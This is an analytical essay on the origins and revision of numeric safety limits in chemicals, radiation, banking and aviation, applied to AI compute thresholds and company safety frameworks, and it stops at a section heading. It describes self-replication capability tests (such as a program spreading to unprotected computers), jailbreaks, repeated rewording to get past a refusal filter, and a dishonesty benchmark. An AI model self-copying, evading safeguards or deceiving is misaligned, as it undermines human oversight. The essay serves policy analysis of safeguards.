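Roach and Rappaport provide the most systematic evidence. They found that about one worker in six had suffered ill effects at or below the limits. Of the 488 chemicals on the 1976 list, 225 had limits that relied at least partly on human experience. They obtained about 80 percent of the published human studies and kept those that gave both the exposure and the number of people affected, which left 70 substances. On the 1986 list, the limits closely followed the exposures in the cited studies (r² = 0.61), while exposure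 relative to the limit was only weakly related to harm (r² = 0.17). The typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure studied. They also reread the studies behind 28 of the 1976 limits, and for 21 of those limits, researchers had long since reported ill effects at lower exposures.

Half the groups had about ten people or fewer, and many of the ill effects were irritation or complaints about a smell. But leaving out the irritants changes little, since 15 percent of people exposed at or below limits meant to prevent damage to health still had ill effects. The correlation between limits and exposures is easier to challenge, because employers presumably controlled the most poisonous chemicals most tightly, and a committee that cared only about health would also have set low limits for those. Paustenbach and colleagues credit workplace limits with sparing millions of people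 serious harm. But they also acknowledge that engineering and cost had traditionally ruled out levels low enough to protect the most susceptible workers, which supports Roach and Rappaport's main conclusion.

German authorities also found the evidence thin, concluding that fewer than 10 percent of their own workplace limits rested on sufficient animal tests and field experience, according to Castleman and Ziem (1988). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) nevertheless adopted nearly the whole American list as law twice, the second time in 1989. The government's own research institute had presented data indicating that the limits for 98 substances were too lenient, according to *Implications of OSHA's reliance on TLVs in developing the air contaminants standard* (1991).

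The one-in-a-million cancer risk does not fit this pattern. Rodricks, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, describes its origin in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*. In 1961 the statistician Nathan Mantel and his colleague William Bryan proposed calling a dose "virtually safe" if it carried a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. The FDA's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, later proposed 1 in 1 million when he needed to define a safe dose for carcinogenic drugs given to livestock. Rodricks calls this a policy choice, not a scientific one. Neither figure came from what drug makers or farmers were doing. Perhaps nobody based the number on industry practice because it was a general rule, which cost nothing until the agency applied it to a particular drug.

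Before that, the FDA had based limits for carcinogens in food on what laboratories could detect. It lowered its limit for aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, by a third as methods improved. By 1972 laboratories could detect a tenth of the new limit, and lowering the limit to match would have condemned a large part of the crop. A limit based on existing practice can therefore reflect the instruments people have as well as the exposures they already accept.

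### 2. The number will outlast its first justification

In 1957 American experts justified a limit of 5 rem a year by pointing to trends in scientific opinion. Later regulators defended the same limit by comparing workers' average risk with the average risk in safe industries.

The meaning of the food factor of 100 has changed even more. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces it to two FDA toxicologists, who chose it arbitrarily as a safety factor for the results of animal tests. It was meant to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the chance that chemicals in food make each other more harmful. An international committee adopted it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

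By the early 1980s regulators no longer counted combined effects as part of the factor. They kept 100 and explained it as 10 for the difference between species times 10 for the differences among people. In 1993 a researcher named Renwick split each 10 into one factor for how the body processes a chemical and another for how strongly the body reacts to it. He admitted that his limited data would have supported a 10 just for the differences between species in processing. But he chose factors that multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

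Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure has also lost its original basis. British officials derived it from an accident rate, but the FAA now states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals. The FAA keeps them because aircraft designed with them, together with other safeguards, have had an acceptable record. The one-in-a-million cancer risk level gained some support nearly half a century after the FDA adopted it, from Finkel and Johnson's recent work on eliciting people's judgments of risk, according to Shrader-Frechette (2024).

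Decades of acceptable results are a better reason to keep a number than the guesses that produced it, so inertia is not always why a limit persists. Limits on single substances change often. Between 1945 and 1988, the recommended workplace limit for benzene fell from 100 ppm to 10, and the limit for vinyl chloride fell from 500 ppm to 5. Numbers probably last longest when many others depend on them. Changing the safety factor for food would have meant reconsidering every limit calculated with it, while a new benzene limit affects only benzene.

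### 3. Definitions and tests will change more often than the number

Banks have had a total capital minimum of 8 percent since 1988, but supervisors have repeatedly changed what counts as capital and how banks weight their assets. Europe has kept its 80 milligram limit for diesel cars since 2014 while replacing the test and revising the conformity factor. In aviation, the probabilities attached to the hazard categories have not changed since Concorde, but the FAA reduced the four British categories to three in 1982 and moved to five in 2024.

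US law allowed carcinogenic livestock drugs only if they left "no residue" in food, and the FDA used its one-in-a-million risk to define that phrase. The agency's 1977 rule required a test sensitive enough to find any residue above the one-in-a-million dose, and a drug passed if that test found nothing. According to the Federal Register (2002), government lawyers later considered whether meat could still have "no residue" if a test found a trace below that dose. The agency then revised the definition, but FDA's *Animal drugs, feeds, and related products* still puts the accepted risk on the order of 1 in 1 million.

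Simply counting changes exaggerates this pattern. A rule usually has one main number and many definitions, so the definitions would change more often even if officials picked changes at random. A fairer comparison is how much each kind of change tightened or loosened the rule. In banking, changes to the definitions had the larger effect, since Basel III more than doubled the common equity that banks needed while keeping the 8 percent figure. For American cars, the government changed the numbers themselves several times between 1975 and 1981, and this affected strictness more than changes to the definitions did. Definitions are likely to account for most of the change where a new number needs a new political agreement but a technical committee can alter the rest of the rule.

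### 4. Deadlines or consequences will soften when a major party is about to miss the limit

In 1977 Congress loosened its car emission limits just before manufacturers would have broken them. Banks got eight years to meet Basel III in full, and carmakers got an extra year to meet the European road test. Legislators can also weaken the consequence of crossing a limit before a law passes. In 1989 the main US bills on toxic air pollutants would have used a fixed cancer risk to decide how strict emission standards had to be. The final 1990 law turned that limit into a threshold, and according to Rosenthal and colleagues, crossing it only triggered further consideration by the regulator.

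Regulators sometimes hold to a strict requirement, and they are most likely to soften one when the government cannot accept the regulated party shutting down. Farmers had used the synthetic hormone DES since about 1950 to make livestock grow faster. The FDA ended this use in 1979, partly because residues in food failed its new one-in-a-million test. Farmers could presumably raise cattle without DES, whereas almost the whole American car industry would have missed its 1977 deadline.

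A postponement may also be sensible, as the EPA's 1973 delay for catalytic converters was. The historical record overstates how often deadlines slip, because nobody has a reason to postpone a deadline when companies finish just in time.

### 5. Tightening will follow newly measured harm, a disaster or cheaper compliance

New cancer estimates led to the lower radiation limit of 1990, and a financial crisis led to Basel III. The response to DES followed the same pattern. Researchers had some evidence in the 1960s that DES caused cancer in animals, but the FDA acted against its use in livestock only after researchers linked it to cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

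American courts have made evidence of harm partly a legal requirement. OSHA had tried to reduce workers' exposure to carcinogens as far as technology allowed. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its stricter benzene limit because the agency had not shown a significant risk, as *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts. OSHA adopted a limit of 1 ppm in 1987, according to *Interpretation and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits*. That was a tenth of the limit the professional body still recommended a year later.

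These triggers cover so many situations that the expectation might rule out almost nothing. It does rule out tightening a limit out of caution alone, without new evidence, an accident or a fall in costs. The American radiation committee came close to doing this in 1957, although research on genetic harm had advanced.

Lawsuits can also prompt regulators to set numeric limits. After a 1987 court decision, the EPA adopted a general policy that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, according to the National Academies. For as many people as possible, the risk was to be no more than 1 in 1 million.

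A disaster does not guarantee lasting change either. American regulators proposed higher capital requirements after three sizeable banks failed in 2023, then proposed lower ones in 2026.

### 6. Limits that bind competitors will be settled by relative cost

A company can accept an expensive rule if it costs its rivals as much, and may welcome a rule that costs them more. The United States sought common bank rules partly because it feared that stricter American rules would favour foreign banks. Large American banks split in 2026 over how their capital surcharge should treat short-term funding. If this is right, an outsider who knows what a rule would cost each firm should be able to predict most of the firms' positions on it.

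Aviation is a possible counterexample. American and European authorities aligned their rules around the British probabilities in the 1980s, and the FAA mentions no dispute about who would pay, though an agency's own history may omit such disputes. But a manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic saves money when both authorities accept the same proof of safety, so competition can favour agreement.

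Industry pressure on workplace limits is a separate matter. According to Roach and Rappaport, a former chairman of the committee hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants. If that happened, employers were protecting themselves against stricter limits, which they could do without competing with each other.

### How much weight the expectations can bear

The evidence comes from seven fields, counting the four extra examples. None of these expectations clearly holds in all seven. Even one that did could be wrong for a third of all limits, because an expectation with that failure rate would still hold in all seven by chance about 6 percent of the time.

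The fields are also not independent. According to *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science*, radiation experts adopted the linear no-threshold model as a cautious assumption, and regulators of chemical carcinogens later took a similar approach. The early workplace committees used principles like those for food additives. Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden based their workplace lists on the American one, so their agreement with it is almost no additional evidence.

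All seven fields have limits that lasted long enough to attract historians. A number that officials proposed and dropped within two years would seldom appear in such a sample, so the sample makes limits look more durable than they are. It also leaves out hazards that regulators barely acted on. Under a US law against "unreasonable" chemical risks, the government had taken only 22 actions on five substances in about 14 years, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

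Hindsight is harder to correct for. When the outcomes are known, it is easy to find a pattern and call the cases that don't fit exceptions. Anyone who draws up such a list in late 2026 may also have seen how AI thresholds have changed since 2023, so a match between the list and those changes is weaker evidence than a forecast from 2022 would have been.

### Where AI may break the analogy

Mutscheller could examine exposed workers, and the Concorde officials had an accident rate. The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, have no comparable record. The cancer-risk case suggests that people will choose numbers anyway. Researchers could observe tumour risks only down to about 1 in 10, so they used statistical models to estimate doses with far smaller risks. Several of these models fitted the observations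 equally well but gave widely different estimates for low doses. AI catastrophes lack even 1-in-10 observations, so the numbers would depend more on assumptions. Newly measured harm would also be less likely to prompt tighter limits, unless companies and governments accept test results or minor incidents as a substitute.

Developers also replace AI models within months, while car engines change more slowly and a roentgen of X-rays does the same damage in any decade. This should make definitions and tests even less stable than in the older fields, but it could also make the numbers themselves change sooner. The aflatoxin limit is a small precedent, since it was tied to improving laboratory methods and soon became impractical to follow.

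The third difference is who sets the limit. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and developers must show that their products meet it. AI relied mainly on developers governing themselves. A developer that writes its own threshold can place it near current practice without persuading a committee. If it is about to cross the threshold, it can change the wording or the safeguards, although outsiders may object. Relative cost would still matter, but each company would weigh it privately against what its rivals might do.

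The list of workplace exposure limits is probably the closest precedent for AI capability thresholds. A professional body wrote it for specialists who would use their own judgment, and repeatedly warned that the limits were "not fine lines" between safe and dangerous air. In 1968 the US government still wrote about 400 of them into its rules for federal contractors, Paustenbach and colleagues report, and OSHA later extended them to workplaces generally.

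## The first AI thresholds: training compute in law and capabilities in company policies

On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Less than six weeks later, European Union negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for their AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first thresholds in the same few months, but based them on what a model can do.

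### How to count training operations

An AI model consists of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts them again and again as the model processes text, which it handles in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For most language models, a good estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

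Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute was therefore nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta reported using Nvidia H100 chips for 30.84 million hours. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Meta achieved roughly 40 percent of that speed, which gives a total of 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by about a sixth. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) noted that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, but thought the details hardly mattered while the compute used for the largest models was growing fourfold every year.

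In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated that 10²⁵ operations would cost about $10 million and 10²⁶ about $104 million. He assumed that an H100 costs $2 an hour and added 50% for bugs and failed runs. He also assumed a less precise number format than Meta's, which makes the chips twice as fast. At Meta's precision, the costs would roughly double.

Both thresholds are totals, not speeds, although ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave them in operations "per second". Biden's order had a separate speed threshold, which applied to large computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

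### Why 10²⁶ and 10²⁵

The best evidence for how the White House chose its threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from a press briefing that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security attended. Scharre said an official explained that the threshold was meant to miss current models but probably catch the next generation (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of that amount. Scharre also said that experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model, a task the order left to the Commerce Department.

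So officials based the threshold on the largest existing model, not on an estimate of harm. They also set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler doubted that compute was a good guide to the risk from specialised biological tools, where data quality matters much more.

The AI Act does not contain a calculation that leads to 10²⁵ either. It presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. When the European Commission explained the deal in December 2023, it said the number covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the American number arbitrary, lists estimates above the EU threshold for GPT-4 (2.2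 × 10²⁵) and Gemini 1.5 (5.0 × 10²⁵), and below it for Anthropic's Claude 2 (3.9 × 10²⁴).

The negotiators probably also had political reasons to choose a threshold that caught few companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers. A high threshold let negotiators keep strict duties while applying them mostly to American companies. This motive is an inference from the governments' positions, since the negotiators have not published a detailed account of how they reached the number. Clark guessed in March 2024 that the French company Mistral had already crossed the threshold, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

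That prediction has held up fairly well for the number of models. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler counted one model officially reported above 10²⁵, Inflection-2, and a few more that outsiders estimated were. By April 2025 there were about 30, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

The same count included only two public models above 10²⁶, and President Trump had revoked Biden's order three months earlier. Any model that the American threshold covered was probably still unreleased at the time. The threshold came close to working as its designers intended, but the order ended before the next generation of models arrived.

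### From federal order to state law

The order's 10²⁶ threshold remained in use after the order was revoked. California's legislature had already included it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Clark calculated that 10²⁶ operations would cost almost exactly that much. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but required less. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

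| Measure | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
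| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and a cost of $100 million | Test for and prevent serious harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶; some duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

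The federal government has moved away from counting operations. In January 2025 the Biden administration used 10²⁶ again in export rules, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which officials would identify the most powerful models with a classified test of their hacking ability, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers can choose to give the government access 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order rules out any mandatory licence, so crossing this threshold does not oblige a company to do anything.

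Europe still uses 10²⁵. The Commission can change the number, but the AI Act provides no formula for doing so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler argue that the law already implies regular updates, because it defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving.

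### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The California and New York laws also set numeric thresholds for harm. Both define a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This definition determines which dangers a company's published framework must address.

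Neither law explains these figures, and earlier drafts used different ones. SB 1047 referred to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the New York legislature first passed its bill with a figure of 100 people. New York switched to 50 when it aligned its law with California's, which made it easier for companies to comply with both laws but did not reflect new evidence about AI accidents.

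Unlike the criteria for aircraft and nuclear plants, the definition sets a minimum severity for incidents but no limit on their probability. Under SB 53, a company must decide for itself what probability is acceptable and describe how it decided.

Companies had already chosen much higher figures for harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed disasters causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these figures with references to harms such as existential threats. The company deals with legal definitions like California's in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under the state laws, but probably not under Anthropic's policy.

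### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. On average, models trained with more compute make better predictions and have more abilities, including dangerous ones. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and cloud companies can verify it without learning trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold spares small firms.

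Some mistakes by a filter are acceptable if regulators can correct them. The AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and lets the Commission classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

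Opponents of SB 1047 objected to using any numeric threshold. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took 10²⁶ operations. This would be a good argument against a ban, but it is much weaker against a duty to test or report. According to ABC News, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the threshold excluded models already known to be unable to cause critical harm. That is a reason not to set the threshold much lower, but it does not show that danger begins near 10²⁶.

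The more serious objections are about how quickly the number goes out of date. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Suppose an ability required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. At the slowest rate, a developer could have reached it three years later with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below even the European threshold. At the fastest rate, it would have taken only about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which two or three ordinary AI chips from 2020 could perform in a week. Progress that fast cannot have continued for three years across all abilities, but the objection holds even at the slowest rate.

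Regulators could still have reason to move the threshold in either direction. As training becomes more efficient, smaller training runs become dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, or hundreds of small companies cross it, regulators have reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler accept both arguments. Proposals for international agreements set widely different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include numbers. One would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷.

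Which models cross a threshold also depends on whether training compute includes fine-tuning, the further training a company can use to improve a finished model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Biden's order did not specify this. The AI Act and SB 53 include fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding it because it usually added only about 1 percent to the total and companies repeat it many times. Their advice made sense in May 2024, but developers have since used far more compute for this stage, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

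A model can also use more computation after training, when it answers a question, by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁶ because it does more work per answer. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews in the EU, the United States and Britain counts this computation. Counting it would be difficult because training happens once, in a few large data centres, while a popular model answers questions from millions of people, and monitoring those questions would intrude on their privacy.

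Compute is therefore still useful for deciding whom to ask for information, but a poor basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. LawAI, a legal research group, advised California to have a capable body regularly update which models its policy covers. SB 53 partly follows this approach by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

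### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Capability thresholds are meant to track danger more directly than training compute does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first company framework, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training such a model, and to pause if it did not.

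Nobody can test for danger continuously while a model is training, so Anthropic needed rules for how often to test and how much margin to leave. It measured training in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level at which its tests would trigger an alarm and the level it considered dangerous.

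Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute.

1. A sixfold buffer means that the tests raise an alarm from 100 units upward.
2. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing.
3. The next test comes at four times that level, or 396 units. The alarm goes off and Anthropic pauses training.
4. The model is still a third below the dangerous level.

If the tests had been eight times apart, the second one would have come at 792 units, which would have been too late. The buffer therefore had to be larger than the interval between tests, and this was the only reason Anthropic gave for the number. A buffer of five or ten would also have met this requirement, as would a buffer of three with tests at every doubling.

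The calculation also assumes that Anthropic could design tests that give a warning at one sixth of the dangerous level. That would have required knowing where the danger begins and how abilities grow with compute. Anthropic knew neither, and wrote only that it had "aimed" for a sixfold buffer. Toxicologists who divide a dose by 100 start with a dose from an animal experiment.

A sixfold margin also doesn't last very long. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, the low end of the estimates, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. The whole margin would then cover less than nine months of progress, and the part left after a late test would cover about two months.

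Anthropic's other numbers concerned how hard to look for dangerous abilities. A model would count as level 3 if techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets it use tools could bring out such an ability for less than 1 percent of its training budget. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means less than $1 million. The test was meant to account for what a thief could do with a stolen model, although a government that stole one could spend more. Anthropic did not explain why it chose 1 percent, but the figure matches what companies then usually spent on fine-tuning.

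This allowance may also have been large compared with the buffer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after training can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Anthropic's tests were supposed to include the best techniques known at the time, so the buffer had to cover only later discoveries. But a single discovery near the top of that range would have used up the sixfold buffer.

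To define its threshold for self-copying, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads to unprotected computers. A model crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time could probably be improved easily. Each try had a budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

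These rules are stricter than a 50 percent pass mark suggests. A model with a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each try has a 65 percent chance of passing a given task, and a 77 percent chance of passing at least three out of five. But Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change, and compared the effort to "building the airplane while flying it". If a test proved too sensitive, the company could replace it and continue training, as long as it updated the policy first. Anthropic revised the policy extensively from 2024 onward.

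### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. A model reached "high" for weapons if, for example, it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological or chemical threat.

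OpenAI gave a reason for every level, which Anthropic had not done. For weapons, the levels rise with the number of people who could cause harm. Medium covers help for experts, who are few and have reputations to lose. High covers help for people who have taken introductory university courses, and critical covers help for anyone. The order is sensible, but it does not show how much help is too much. OpenAI called the levels "speculative", and its sample scorecard had "X%" where the test results and pass marks would go. Aleksander Madry, who led the work, said "We really need to have science" in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

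Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A model would reach one of the biosecurity levels by "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop a known biological threat. The wording is close to OpenAI's and leaves the same question open.

The three companies chose different intervals between tests. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold one. If effective compute rose 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. Testing takes staff and delays training, so each company had to balance these burdens against the risk of missing something. None of them published a calculation for its interval, and they may not have made one.

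Governments then encouraged other companies to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which the risks of a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They pledged not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a similar pledge by 17 Chinese developers.

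The Seoul commitments gave companies a deadline but no numbers. Each company could choose its own thresholds, so the 16 companies, which had competing products, did not have to agree on a common one, whereas bank supervisors in 1988 did. This probably made the commitments easier to sign, but it also made the resulting thresholds hard to compare. Pistillo reports complaints that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means. British government guidance had asked for thresholds specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

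### xAI's numeric scores

One signatory, Elon Musk's company xAI, did publish numbers. Under its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a public test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

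These limits apply to how a model behaves, whereas the other companies' thresholds concern what it can do. A model could know how to make a pathogen and still meet the first condition by refusing to help. An outsider with the same questions could check the scores, which largely resolves the complaint about vague wording. But the scores are less closely tied to catastrophe than the other companies' descriptions are.

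xAI did not explain how it had arrived at either figure. One could calculate a limit on restricted answers from the number of people likely to ask, how often they would try and how much a successful answer would help them. The number of tries matters a great deal. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who rewords a request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one version will often block the next, but a low average does not rule out a persistent user.

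The honesty limit is even harder to connect to a level of harm, because nothing suggests that a model becomes unsafe when its rate of lying on such a test rises from 49 to 51 percent. xAI most likely chose a round number its models could already meet. That same month, it reported a dishonesty rate of 43 percent for Grok 4, its leading model.

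## How Anthropic revised its thresholds, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic kept the numbers in its 2023 policy for thirteen months. It then revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, dropping the sixfold buffer, the preset tests and the promise to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists each revision, usually with a reason. It is better evidence of what changed than of why, because the reasons are Anthropic's own.

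| Version | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to self-copy leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Abilities at that level do not call for level 3 safeguards |
| | Tests at least every six months instead of three | The shorter interval left too little time for thorough tests |
| | No fixed sixfold buffer or 1 percent rule | Specific methods go out of date, and nobody can yet predict the right buffer |
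| | A reasoned case that a model is well below each threshold, instead of preset tests | Preset tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one, and a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than level 3 safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main danger comes from jailbreaks, not theft |
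| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; company plans separate from advice to the industry; Risk Reports | Risk depends on what every developer does |
| 3.1, April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Closer to the original intent |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Closer to the threat of concern |
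| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold | To capture only self-reinforcing progress |
| | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to everyone with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive |

### October 2024: fewer fixed numbers

Version 2.0 turned self-copying, one of the 2023 triggers for level 3 safeguards, into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic runs more tests and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but does not have to apply them. The company said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at this level were dangerous enough to require level 3 safeguards.

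Anthropic had also broken some of its own rules, mostly in small ways. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they could not predict it with confidence using their methods. Version 2.0 brought the rules closer to what the company could do by replacing the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would change a model's abilities.

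Anthropic kept its rule of testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute. But without a buffer, nobody can check whether that interval is short enough.

The change with the largest effect was that Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This gave its staff more discretion over which tests to use. It also meant that a model could need stronger safeguards simply because nobody could show it was safe without them.

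### May 2025: a capability that Anthropic could not rule out

Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough from the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and level 3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic activated those safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model had passed this threshold.

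The test results were suggestive but not decisive. In one trial, described in the model's system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a new model), participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet sources scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. But the trial measured only written plans, and someone with a good plan may still fail to make the weapon in the laboratory.

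Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, reported that the company had run a well-funded randomised trial and still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would visibly cross.

The safeguards included separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights (its parameters).

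In version 2.2, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all employees under a government's control, as well as any sophisticated insider acting alone. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) than from theft.

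The argument makes sense for that threat, but the deadline probably mattered too. According to Karnofsky, some staff believed the standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He thought that goal was unrealistic in the time available. Under that reading, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or miss its own requirement.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

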